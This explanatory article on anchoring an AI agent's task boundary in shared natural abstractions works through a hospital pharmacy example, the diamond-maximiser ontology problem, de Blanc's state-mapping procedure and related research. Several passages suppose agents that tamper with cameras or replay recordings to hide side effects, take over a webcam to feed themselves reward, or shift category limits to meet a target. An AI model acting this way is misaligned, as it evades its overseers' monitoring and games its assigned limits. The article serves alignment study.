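# Defining an AI agent's task boundary with concepts shared by humans and machines

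## What it means to define a task boundary with shared concepts

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders, editing files or moving a robot arm. Someone who gives an agent a task usually wants it to change a few things and leave the rest alone. The task domain is the part of the world that the agent is allowed to affect while it does the task. The task boundary is the rule that determines which things and effects are inside that domain.

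To follow such a rule, the agent needs a concept of where its task ends. That concept is part of its world model, the internal model it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. World models change as agents learn, so a boundary defined in an old model may pick out the wrong thing in a new one, or nothing at all. One possible remedy is to define the boundary using natural abstractions, which are concepts that a wide variety of learners of the same world would come to use. Such a boundary would not be tied to any one model, so it might still pick out the right thing after the model changes.

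### Why confine an agent to its task

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the aim of building an AI that confines itself "domesticity". He reasoned that telling a very capable AI how to behave in the world at large looks extremely hard, because the instructions would have to settle every trade-off in every situation that could arise, but that telling it how to behave in one particular situation might be feasible. Designers could therefore try to give the AI goals that keep it to small-scale action in a narrow setting. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, quotes the passage and adds the basic worry that the AI might not understand a small, constrained area of impact the way we do.

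Domesticity leaves an AI with no motive to get out, while locking it in makes it unable to. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes the two as complementary safeguards and adds that a smaller world is easier to describe. It also lists an open research question about how to make an AI care about only a small part of the world without interfering with the larger world for the sake of that part. Such interference is the main difficulty, because many things in the outside world could help the AI achieve its goals inside the boundary.

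Arbital is an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its article *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, since more effort always gives a better result. Arbital's worked example comes from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop.

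Suppose the broomstick scores an outcome as 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and as 0 otherwise. Although this goal covers only one cauldron, has a deadline and has a top score that is easy to reach, adding another bucket is always the better choice. The broomstick maximises its expected score, which equals the probability it assigns to meeting the goal. That probability never reaches exactly 1, because its cameras may have failed or its memory may hold an error. Another bucket might raise the probability from 0.9990 to 0.9991.

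The article's fix is to have the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, carry it out and stop. This removes the motive for endless effort but does not limit side effects. A plan that floods the whole workshop also fills the cauldron, and so does a plan that fills it and destroys the world after one o'clock. Because a bounded goal does not guarantee bounded effects, the agent needs a separate rule about effects, which is what a task boundary is.

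Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* extends the idea from single goals to whole systems. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to learn new domains much as people do.) A task-directed AGI carries out a series of limited orders from its users, whereas what Bostrom calls a Sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own. A task-directed AGI can ask questions before and during the job, and it may need only modest powers. Describing "cure cancer without killing the patients" should also be easier than describing everything people value. Yudkowsky's (2016) *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives a small example of the target, an AI that can paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. The drawback is that users keep command of a powerful system for as long as it runs, which is a constant temptation.

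In the discussion below the Arbital article, a critic doubted that limiting an agent to tasks saves much work. The critic argued that to follow a rule like "do no harm", an agent must predict what the user would describe as harm, and that an agent that predicts people that well hardly needs their orders. The reply was that "avoid needless effects, and tell me about the large ones" is probably much easier to teach or specify than the whole of human value, though still hard. The two sides did not resolve this disagreement, which matters for any task boundary because it concerns whether an agent can learn what lies outside its task by studying the world, or only by modelling its users' opinions.

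Naming a task does not define its boundary. Arbital's *Real-world domain* points out that a chess program wins by outputting good moves, but an agent that can reason about everything could also win by making faces at its opponent. A general-purpose robot driver could run a hedge fund and hire a human to drive the car. Engineers also cannot simply leave out the unwanted abilities. According to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, a general system does not have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so engineers cannot set its ability in each to a different level.

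### A hospital pharmacy as the running example

An agent that manages a hospital pharmacy might reorder medicines, control the refrigerators and release prescriptions to the wards, all under the rule "change nothing outside the pharmacy".

The boundary has a physical part, made up of rooms, shelves and refrigerators, and an institutional part, made up of accounts, orders and permissions. The institutional part exists because staff, suppliers and auditors treat it as existing. The two parts do not cover exactly the same things. A crate in the loading bay may belong to the pharmacy's account even though it is outside the walls, and a visitor's handbag on the counter is not part of the agent's task even though it is inside them. Fringe cases are things like these, where it is unclear or disputable which side of the boundary they fall on.

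A rule against side effects, read literally, would forbid the task itself, because every order lowers a supplier's stock and every dose changes a patient. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) explain in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that anything an AI does or fails to do alters the arrangement of particles across all later time. A usable rule has to ignore trivial changes, such as the US president's atoms ending up slightly to the left of where they would have been, and still catch the changes people care about.

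Restricting what the hospital's pharmacy agent can do helps, but the hospital also needs to limit the effects of the agent's actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes an agent's affordances, meaning the scope of action open to it, from its goal-directedness, meaning its preference for some outcomes over others. Even if the pharmacy agent could use only an order form, it could still buy up the region's supply of an antibiotic to keep its own shelves full, taking only actions it had permission to take.

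Most technical work on limiting an AI agent's effects has tried to limit their size. Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight. They measure impact against a world in which the AI was never turned on. Naiff and Goel (2023) review this research in *Low-impact agency* and describe its aim as achieving the task and then doing "nothing else", but they concede that a formal definition remains elusive. A task boundary concerns where effects fall as well as how large they are. Both approaches depend heavily on the vocabulary used to describe the world.

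### Three ways to state the boundary

An ontology is the set of objects, categories and variables in which a world model is expressed. The pharmacy agent's ontology might include shelves, medicines, wards and suppliers. Some of its variables are latent, meaning that the agent infers them instead of observing them directly. For example, the agent infers the true number of morphine ampoules in the safe from camera images, invoices and dispensing records. A re-carving is a change in the ontology, such as splitting one category into several, merging two, or replacing a whole scheme. An anchor is whatever fixes which part of the world the boundary refers to, before and after a re-carving.

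The most concrete option is to define the boundary by sensor readings. The hospital could require every camera, door counter and stock scanner outside the pharmacy to show what it would have shown without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein develop a version of this that records millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty R is the largest gap, over all combinations of values, between the probability of that combination with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The quantities need no agreed meaning, and the Shanghai figure could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire, because the hope is that tracking so many quantities will keep the AI from doing anything drastic.

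Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control and set the quantities to whatever values it liked, so the method has to catch the AI before it does. In the pharmacy, the method can fail with a less powerful agent. A reading is only evidence about a ward, and an agent that blocks a camera or replays an old recording can alter the ward without changing the reading. Permissions are an even bigger problem because no sensor registers them. The scanner reads the same barcode whether or not the person who signed for the drug had the authority to.

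Another option is to write the boundary in variables of the agent's present model: the agent may change *pharmacy stock* and must leave *ward stock* alone. This is an improvement because the rule now concerns the boxes themselves, and blocking a camera does not change how many are on the ward. But the agent's model can change as it learns. Suppose the agent finds that it predicts shortages better by following each batch of medicine from the factory to the patient, so it replaces both variables with a single one for the stage each batch has reached. The old rule now refers to variables that no longer exist, a kind of loss that Bostrom and others have explored in thought experiments. It may be more dangerous if the old label survives on a new variable with slightly different contents, because then no error message reveals the change. The match may also have been poor from the start. A variable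 that the designers label "pharmacy" could easily also cover the courier's van, because the contents of the van and the shelves tend to change together.

The remaining option is to state the boundary using a concept that the people and the agent share. The rule then refers to a feature of the world, rather than to a sensor or a slot in a particular model. The feature must be distinctive enough that any competent model, old or new, will contain something that corresponds to it. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns whether the world has such features and whether they are the ones people care about.

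### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in April 2021 at the start of a research project. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims, and temperature illustrates each of them.

The first claim, abstractability, is that for most physical systems the information relevant far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. The air in the pharmacy's vaccine refrigerator contains trillions of trillions of molecules. Each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about the molecules' positions and speeds, so these details soon become useless for prediction. Wentworth's idealised version is a box of perfectly bouncing balls, in which chaos erases all information except the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. For a gas, a few quantities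 such as temperature, pressure and volume therefore contain nearly all the information relevant to a vial on the far shelf. Wentworth's slides, in Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, illustrate this with the gas law PV = nRT.

The second claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries. For example, a physicist, a neural network and an alien, each trying to predict how refrigerators behave, would all end up with something like temperature. Convergence is a claim about internal structure, so it would fail if two systems made identical predictions but represented the world quite differently.

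The third claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. People used the words "hot" and "cold" long before statistical mechanics existed, and those words match the physics fairly well.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as a more mathematical claim to be settled by theorems, with experiments as a guide. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* sets out a plan for testing the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review of the programme, separates the hypothesis from one particular mathematical account of the shared concepts. This is useful because any given formalism, including the later one of natural latents, could be wrong even if the broad hypothesis is true.

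"The pharmacy" is a harder case than temperature, though its physical part looks promising. In AXRP's 2022 interview *15 – Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth observes that about six numbers give the position of a water bottle, even though the bottle contains an enormous number of particles. The same is true of shelves and walls. He also connects abstraction to limiting an agent's effects. People care about effects on large-scale things, not how molecules move in the air, so a sound theory of abstraction would give a sound measure of impact.

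The institutional part is more doubtful. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* suggested that a concept is likely to be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, and not on human history or biology, which seems more plausible for "trees" than for "justice". A purchasing account looks closer to justice. But the same commenter noted, and Wentworth agreed, that a concept can become natural when influential agents use it, because anyone who wants to predict those agents then needs it too. Predicting a hospital's deliveries requires some notion of whose account is paying. So an agent might well learn the concept of an account, though the concept would describe people's conduct, which can change in ways that the gas law cannot.

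### Four tests for an anchor

Even if the hypothesis is true, a shared concept must pass four tests before it can anchor a task boundary.

1. The concept exists in both minds. Natural does not mean universal: Wentworth's own example is a tribe near the equator that never meets snow and never forms the concept. People with different tools can also carve up the same sea differently. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a "reference" island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars, and some Western anthropologists mistook it for an emergency refuge. A pharmacy agent that had learned only from stock tables might have no concept of a room.

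2. People can locate the concept in the agent. It is no help if "pharmacy" exists somewhere among millions of internal numbers and the designers cannot connect their rule to it. Wentworth's reason for optimism is that natural abstractions are, he thinks, approximately discrete, with no two of them arbitrarily close together, so that rough pointing is enough. He compares a baby who learns "apple" from one or two examples, despite the astronomical number of ways to sort images into apples and non-apples. His project's ultimate aim is an "abstraction thermometer", a procedure that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard form.

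3. The concept survives re-carving. When people first saw wood under a microscope and found cells, they did not conclude that the things in the forest had never been trees. They learned something new about trees. Land ownership fared differently. American law traditionally gave a landowner everything above the land to an indefinite height, until aeroplanes made that unworkable and lawmakers narrowed the concept. An agent that had kept the old concept would have enforced a boundary that nobody wanted any longer. An agent that had revised the concept by its own lights would have redrawn its own limits.

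4. The concept holds when the agent searches for exceptions. Asked whether a whale is a fish, Wentworth answers that concepts are clusters, with central members and members near the edge, and that a cluster can be perfectly well defined without a sharp line around it. That is good enough for conversation. An agent with a target to meet has a reason to go looking for the edge, and it may find that expired stock stops counting against the pharmacy once it sits in the loading bay. One countermeasure on Arbital's list of open problems is a conservative concept boundary: given some examples of burritos, draw a simple category around them that admits as few other things as possible. For the pharmacy agent this would mean treating the loading bay as outside until someone tells it otherwise. Such caution costs some useful work, and it gives no protection against a case that looks central by every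 feature the agent measures and that any pharmacist would still place outside.

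## Thought experiments in which a boundary is lost when the world model changes

A boundary written in the variables of an agent's current model can stop referring to the same things when that model changes. The standard illustration, described in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a goal with almost no vagueness. Ontology identification is the problem of keeping a goal attached to the same things in the world while the agent's model changes. Peter de Blanc posed it in a 2011 paper, along with a possible remedy, a mathematical map from the old model to the new one.

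### The diamond maximiser

The thought experiment defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. It also gives the agent unlimited computing power, and assumes that nothing in the environment can reach its processor and that the agent meets no other agents like itself. If something still goes wrong, the likely cause is the link between the goal and the model.

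These thought experiments start from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input and gives most weight to simple programs that have predicted well so far. Its designers know what the programs' outputs mean, because they have to match a webcam's signal, but know nothing about how the programs work inside. One program might simulate every atom in the room, and the designers would have no way to find the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could take over the webcam and feed itself pictures.

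So the designers restrict the agent, now called AIXI-atomic, to programs they can read. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them before they knew about nuclei. Each atom is a record with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the agent counts type-6 records whose list contains exactly four type-6 atoms. This count works in every hypothesis because they all use the same format.

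Then the agent runs in our universe and sees the results of nuclear experiments. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons surrounded by electrons, and would go on making diamonds. This is rebinding, or deciding what an old concept refers to in a new ontology. AIXI-atomic cannot do this because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest remaining explanation of its data is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent therefore tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer, and nobody knows what it would do as a result.

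Letting the agent consider nuclear universes would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose it does consider them, but its counting function finds no type-6 records there and returns the same number, c, for all of them. If p is the probability of those universes, the expected score of an action a is

EU(a) = p·c + (1 − p)·D(a),

where D(a) is the expected amount of diamond in the worlds that do have fundamental carbon atoms. The first term is the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions by D(a) alone, even if p is 0.999999. A person would normally ignore a one-in-a-million possibility, but this agent has nothing else to compare its actions by. Giving a set of worlds zero probability and giving them all the same value lead to identical behaviour, which is why Arbital describes the agent as caring only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

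A task boundary can drop out of the calculation in the same way. Suppose an agent has Armstrong and Levinstein's objective U = u − μR, where u rewards the task and R penalises effects outside the hospital pharmacy. Suppose also that the agent's world model changes and no longer has a variable called *ward stock*, and that the function that computes R then returns zero for every action. If u can still be computed, the agent keeps pursuing its task with no penalty for side effects.

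A rule that lists the only things the agent may change is safer against this failure than one that lists what it must not change. Once the names on the list disappear, the second kind of rule no longer forbids anything, while the first leaves the agent with nothing to do, which the pharmacists would notice the same morning. Listing what the agent may change doesn't help, though, when a name survives on a variable with different contents.

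### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

The diamond problem has two difficulties. The first, unknown substrate, is that the designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by quarks, but there may be something more basic than quarks. People have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so it would be rash to assume that physics has found the most basic level.

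The second is unknown representation, in which the designers know exactly what diamond is but not where the agent's model represents it. This problem arises whenever an agent finds a more efficient way to store or compute what it already knows, even without any mistake in physics. Learning systems do this long before they make discoveries about matter, so Arbital concludes that designers would run into ontology identification well before an agent started formulating new physics.

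The pharmacy agent will probably never revise anyone's view of atoms, but it could still lose its boundary when it reorganizes its records. Its engineers might find and label the numbers that track shelf stock by watching which ones change when a technician takes a box down. A week later, the agent might compress its records and spread the same information over different numbers. Its predictions would be as good as before and the stock would be unchanged, but the engineers' label would be on the wrong numbers.

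Realistic agents also have models with several levels. An engineering agent would think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. A goal defined at a high level might therefore survive changes at lower levels. But when the Arbital article was written, nobody had proposed a formal account of probability for such models, even one that assumed unlimited computing power.

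An agent that is unsure what a concept now refers to can ask its programmers only if its concept of "programmers" still refers to them. If it defined programmers as things made of classical carbon atoms, it could no longer identify any once its world model stopped containing such atoms. The pharmacy agent would face a milder version of this problem if its rule were to consult "the duty pharmacist" and the hospital replaced that post with a rota shared by three sites.

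### Cases that never came up before

Even an agent that finds the right part of its new model has to decide where the concept ends. Once the diamond maximiser learns about neutrons, it can tell carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two more. The two form the same chemical bonds, but carbon-14 is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen, so the agent has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) settles this in advance by defining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and "any number of neutrons". A designer who worked with classical atoms and didn't know about neutrons could not have included that clause and would have had no reason to think it was missing.

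The same thing happens with categories people care about more. Suppose someone has only ever met human beings and objects like rocks, and treats "person" as an indivisible category. They then learn that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, and they meet chimpanzees, which can plan and feel empathy but have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Someone could know every fact about chimpanzee brains without settling how much to care about chimpanzees. But any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will include or exclude chimpanzees, even if its author did not mean to decide the question.

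The old scheme would already have counted a carbon-14 atom as type 6, so the natural default is to keep counting it, whereas the old concept of a person gives no default for chimpanzees. Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem, such as how to rebind "carbon" to at least carbon-12, from the part that depends on values.

Suppose the hospital is tracking 100 consignments of medicine, of which 60 are on the pharmacy's shelves, 15 are in transit to it, 10 are on ward trolleys and 15 are still with suppliers. The agent's old model had only two categories, "inside" and "outside". It classed a consignment as outside when someone ordered it and as inside when someone scanned it onto a shelf, and it had no record of vans or trolleys. The new model has five stages: with the supplier, in transit, on the shelf, on a trolley and used up. None of the 100 consignments is used up yet.

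The old rule settles the 60 on the shelves and the 15 with suppliers. It doesn't settle the other 25, so the new model can draw the line in several places:

- If "inside" means within the pharmacy's walls, 60 consignments are inside.
- If it means paid for by the pharmacy and not yet handed over to a ward, 75 are inside, because the vans count.
- If it means that the pharmacy answers for the medicine until a nurse gives it to a patient, 85 are inside.

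A count of 70, which includes the trolleys but not the vans, is also possible, though it is harder to think of a reason for it.

These readings permit different actions. With a count of 75, the agent may redirect a van. With 85, it may also take medicine back from a ward. The readings also change how much the agent has to do. If its target is to keep at least 80 consignments in the pharmacy, it must bring in 20 more on the first reading and 5 more on the second, while on the third it has already succeeded. An agent that chose the reading that gave it the best score would choose 85. One research aim on the Arbital page is to show that an agent would treat the limits of its categories as historical fact, so that it would gain nothing by shifting them.

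More data will not settle the count, because all of these readings fit the same five-stage model and the same predictions about where every box will be tomorrow. Natural abstractions help only partly. Any competent model of a hospital may well contain the concepts *shelf*, *van* and *trolley*, which would help engineers find them after a re-carving. But 60, 75 and 85 are totals of the boxes in such categories, and having good categories doesn't determine which of them belong to the task.

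### Four kinds of re-carving

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that differ greatly in difficulty. He divides them by how theories relate to each other. For a task boundary, it is more useful to ask whether the new ontology can still express it, which is possible if and only if every new category lies wholly on one side of the boundary.

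**Refinement** splits categories without mixing their contents. If the agent divides shelf stock into refrigerated and unrefrigerated medicine, both parts stay inside the boundary, which doesn't change. Refinement is also the easy case in Pärnpuu's scheme, which relies on what philosophers call bridge laws, statements that connect a category in one theory to a category in another, as physicists connect heat to the motion of molecules. The five-stage model goes beyond refinement because it adds vans and trolleys, which the old categories didn't cover.

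Some refinements are harder because one familiar category has many underlying forms. Pärnpuu's examples are pain, which different patterns of brain activity can produce, and blue eyes, which can come from different combinations of genes. In the pharmacy, "authorised" might mean a signature, a password or a logged phone call. An agent working at the level of signatures and passwords can still express the boundary as a list, but the list becomes incomplete when the hospital introduces fingerprint readers.

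**Merging** two categories can destroy a boundary that depends on the difference between them. Suppose the agent finds that distinguishing shelves from trolleys doesn't improve its forecasts, so it combines them into a single category, "in the building", with 70 consignments. If the hospital had drawn its boundary at the pharmacy's walls, no rule in the new vocabulary can reproduce it. Counting the whole category as inside would give the agent control of 10 consignments that belong to the wards, while counting it as outside would bar the agent from managing the 60 it is responsible for.

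**Replacement** puts a new scheme in place of the old one. The agent might stop sorting medicine by place and sort it by when someone will need it: this week, this month or later. Each group would then contain consignments from shelves, vans, trolleys and suppliers. Pärnpuu's hardest category, incommensurability, is an extreme form of replacement. He takes it from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that Newton's and Einstein's theories account for the same planetary motions with concepts that have no logical connection, even where both use the word "mass". Pärnpuu infers that an agent would need some real understanding of both theories to translate a goal from one to the other. Feyerabend's claim is probably too strong as a guide to what agents will face, because Einstein's equations approach Newton's at low speeds, which would help an agent considerably with the translation.

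**Changes that also alter predictions** are a separate kind because the first three kinds can happen without the agent learning anything new about the world. Suppose the agent discovers that the pharmacy's refrigerators share a cooling circuit with the blood bank. Every object stays on the same side of the boundary, but the agent now predicts that turning down a refrigerator will have an effect outside the boundary. The agent has to give up an action it used to consider harmless, which may puzzle its engineers.

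A wider view of the world can cause similar trouble. Pärnpuu imagines an agent on a four-by-four grid that can move only left and right and has to reach the right-hand end. Someone then adds a fifth square to the top row while the agent is in the second row. It is now unclear whether "the right-hand end" means the end of the agent's own row or the new square, which it can't reach. Pärnpuu would have the agent ignore the added context or take it into account, depending on which preserves the original intent. That is sensible advice for a designer, but it gives the agent no independent way to work out that intent.

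Small errors may be worse than complete failures. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 table in which Stuart Armstrong ranked the dangers of such crises. Armstrong saw no danger if the world became incomprehensible to the AI, and very high danger if its goals were scrambled while it could still act on them, although people might detect that change. He gave the highest rating to a large amount of noise in the goals, because people would struggle to notice it. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy agent that adds the 10 consignments on ward trolleys to its domain is harder to catch than one that loses the concept of a pharmacy altogether.

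### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments below the Arbital article that the puzzle arises from its choice of example. The goal of making diamonds is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. He wrote that everyone agrees this approach is a dead end for realistic goals, and that it looks like one for diamonds too. The serious proposals he knew of defined the desired behaviour through the agent's perceptions and had the agent learn its concepts. He argued that an agent could relearn what a programmer is after adopting a new model of physics, using the same process by which it first learned the concept. More likely, he thought, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its other beliefs, and would even help to shape those other beliefs.

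Six months later he added that he still considered this a serious concern and that Nick Bostrom had independently had the same reaction. When he pressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, they fell back on a subtler justification that, as far as he knew, no one had published. He did accept that getting agents to care about things in the real world was a real problem.

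The objection succeeds against AIXI-atomic. Nobody is likely to build an agent that cannot consider the correct physics, and one that learned about carbon from examples would not stop pursuing diamonds when it learned about protons. The Arbital article acknowledges that the problem is among those more likely to be averted in practice, particularly for a limited system whose programmers know its representation.

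But a machine can learn the wrong concept, as Christiano's later work explains. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using a model that predicts what the camera will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond is really there, so the designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from the model's internal state. They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

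They want the reporter to act as a translator. If the model records what is at every point in space, and a person thinks only of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", the reporter checks which points contain the diamond and gives the matching answer. Another kind of reporter doesn't use the model's information about the room and instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give identical answers throughout training, but when the AI finds a plan that fools the camera, the second reporter says that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification a crucial part of this problem, and ARC, the research centre that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

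So the concept behind "leave the wards alone" could be "leave the wards looking undisturbed to a pharmacist at a monitor". It would update smoothly with every change in the agent's beliefs, as Christiano expected, but it would still be the wrong boundary. Unknown representation therefore remains a problem despite his objection. The designers no longer have to find the concept by hand, but they have to make sure that training has picked out the right one.

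It also leaves the 25 consignments unsettled. In an example from *Implications of automated ontology identification*, the organisers of a paragliding event sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could extend the categories in several sound ways, and they chose based on what they wanted the categories for. An agent that updates its concepts along with its beliefs would also have to choose an extension, and clear examples would not determine which one.

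One reply in the discussion of that essay was that the agent needn't choose, because it can mark unclear cases as ambiguous and look for plans that avoid them. Someone who wants nobody to burn in a volcano doesn't need to decide whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. For the pharmacy, this would mean leaving the 25 consignments alone and not counting them towards any target, which would inconvenience the hospital somewhat but have little other effect.

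The difficulty is knowing which cases are unclear. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its exact mirror image. The dog would look healthy and its organs would work, but it would starve because its body could no longer use ordinary food. A mirrored diamond would be as good as before. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't know to ask about either case. A system that refused to judge anything new wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also refuse when someone moved the dog to another room.

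The essay argues that a system can tell these changes apart only if it knows a lot about what its users value. It acknowledges that its attempt to build a formal impossibility result on this did not succeed, and several commenters thought its assumptions were too strong. The practical point holds without a proof. The pharmacy agent has never seen stock on a newly fitted top shelf or in a delivery van. It should treat the shelf as part of the pharmacy without asking and stop to ask about the van, but the old inside-or-outside records don't distinguish the two.

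## Procedures for carrying a boundary into a new world model

The pharmacy agent cannot determine from its old records whether a delivery van belongs to its task, but its designers can give it other ways to decide. Researchers have proposed ways of rebinding a concept that rely on the structure of the old model, a written description, labelled examples, a trained interpreter, a person's answers, or how well a concept compresses the data. The hospital's 100 consignments are a useful test for all of these methods. Everyone agrees about the 60 on the shelves and the 15 still with suppliers, but people disagree about the 15 in vans and the 10 on ward trolleys.

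### Mapping new states onto old ones

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which posed the problem, also describes a procedure in detail. An agent's goal is a function U that scores each state of its old model, O₀. When the agent adopts a better model, O₁, the new states have no scores. The procedure is to find a function φ that translates each new state into old terms, then score the translation with U. The combined function is written U∘φ. The translation can be uncertain. If φ sends a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, the new state's score is the average of the two old scores, weighted by those probabilities. If U is 1 for everything inside a task boundary and 0 for everything outside it, U∘φ is the probability that a new state counts as inside.

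The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the action and the previous state determine the probability of moving to each new state. The new state then determines how likely each sensor reading is. A model therefore consists of a matrix Tˣ for each action, which gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. He wants φ to depend only on these matrices, not on the states' names. If two models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should match them nearly exactly.

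To achieve this he adds a second function, φ⁻¹, which translates old states into new ones and need not be a true inverse of φ. There are then two ways to predict what action x does in the new model. One is to read it from the new table, T₁ˣ. The other is to translate the present state into old terms, apply the old table T₀ˣ and translate the result back. Good translations make the two predictions agree, and they also make the models expect the same sensor readings. So the procedure looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

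Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Each product reads from right to left. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse substitute for the first. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions clash, so this version follows the paper's description in words.)

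De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four cells long. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, but it then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for φ with a simple program that started from random numbers and kept any change that helped. Different runs gave different answers. The best of ten runs mapped the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the second cell to the second and the fourth to the third. It split the middle cell almost evenly, with probability 0.503 for old cell 2 and 0.496 for old cell 3. The new scores are therefore 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would want.

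This goal was easy to carry over because the agent can see the ends of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same φ would have scored the new second cell at 1 and the new middle cell at about 0.5. The translation is also less accurate than the result suggests. Stepping right from the middle cell of the new corridor always leads to the fourth cell, but computing that step through the old model, with the matrices in the paper, gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

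Suppose the pharmacy agent's only sensor is the last scan on record. A consignment in a van still reads "ordered", and one on a trolley still reads "shelved". The sensor terms in the formula then force φ to map consignments in vans to "outside" and those on trolleys to "inside", because any other choice would predict the wrong reading. This gives a count of 70, which matches the one interpretation of the boundary that is hard to justify. The procedure has correctly recovered what the old model would have recorded, but the old model never contained what the hospital wanted.

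De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so it would need extending if the hospital replaced its scanners. He suggests another line of work, in which designers score only some states of a single model and the agent generalises to the rest. That approach would at least make it explicit that the vans and trolleys have no score, but it would still need a rule for generalising.

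### Translating features into a person's terms

A more recent definition starts from the person's concepts instead of the old model's. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) treat an ontology as a function λ that turns any course of events into a list of numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. They assume that a person values a course of events by a weighted sum of those numbers. A linear ontology translation from a machine's ontology λ̂ to the person's ontology λ is a linear function Ψ such that Ψ∘λ̂ = λ, so each of the person's features must be a weighted sum of the machine's.

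The pharmacy agent's five stages currently contain 15 consignments with the supplier, 15 in transit, 60 on the shelf, 10 on a trolley and 0 used up. The person's feature is the number of consignments inside the boundary. The weights 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 count only the shelf and give 60, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 add the consignments in transit and give 75, and 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 also add those on a trolley and give 85. All three are exact translations, each for a person with a different concept of the pharmacy. A translation therefore shows that the new model can express the person's concept, but the hospital still has to say which concept it has.

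Staff feedback could supply that, and most of the paper is about when it can. A person who judges an agent's work sees only part of it and may misread what they see. Lang and Forré therefore add a second condition, belief compatibility, which requires Ψ to also translate what the machine's model infers from an observation into what the person believes on seeing it. They prove that if both conditions hold, the machine's model can be used in place of the person's. If the observations are also varied enough, the person's feedback is sufficient to work out what they value, even in cases they never saw.

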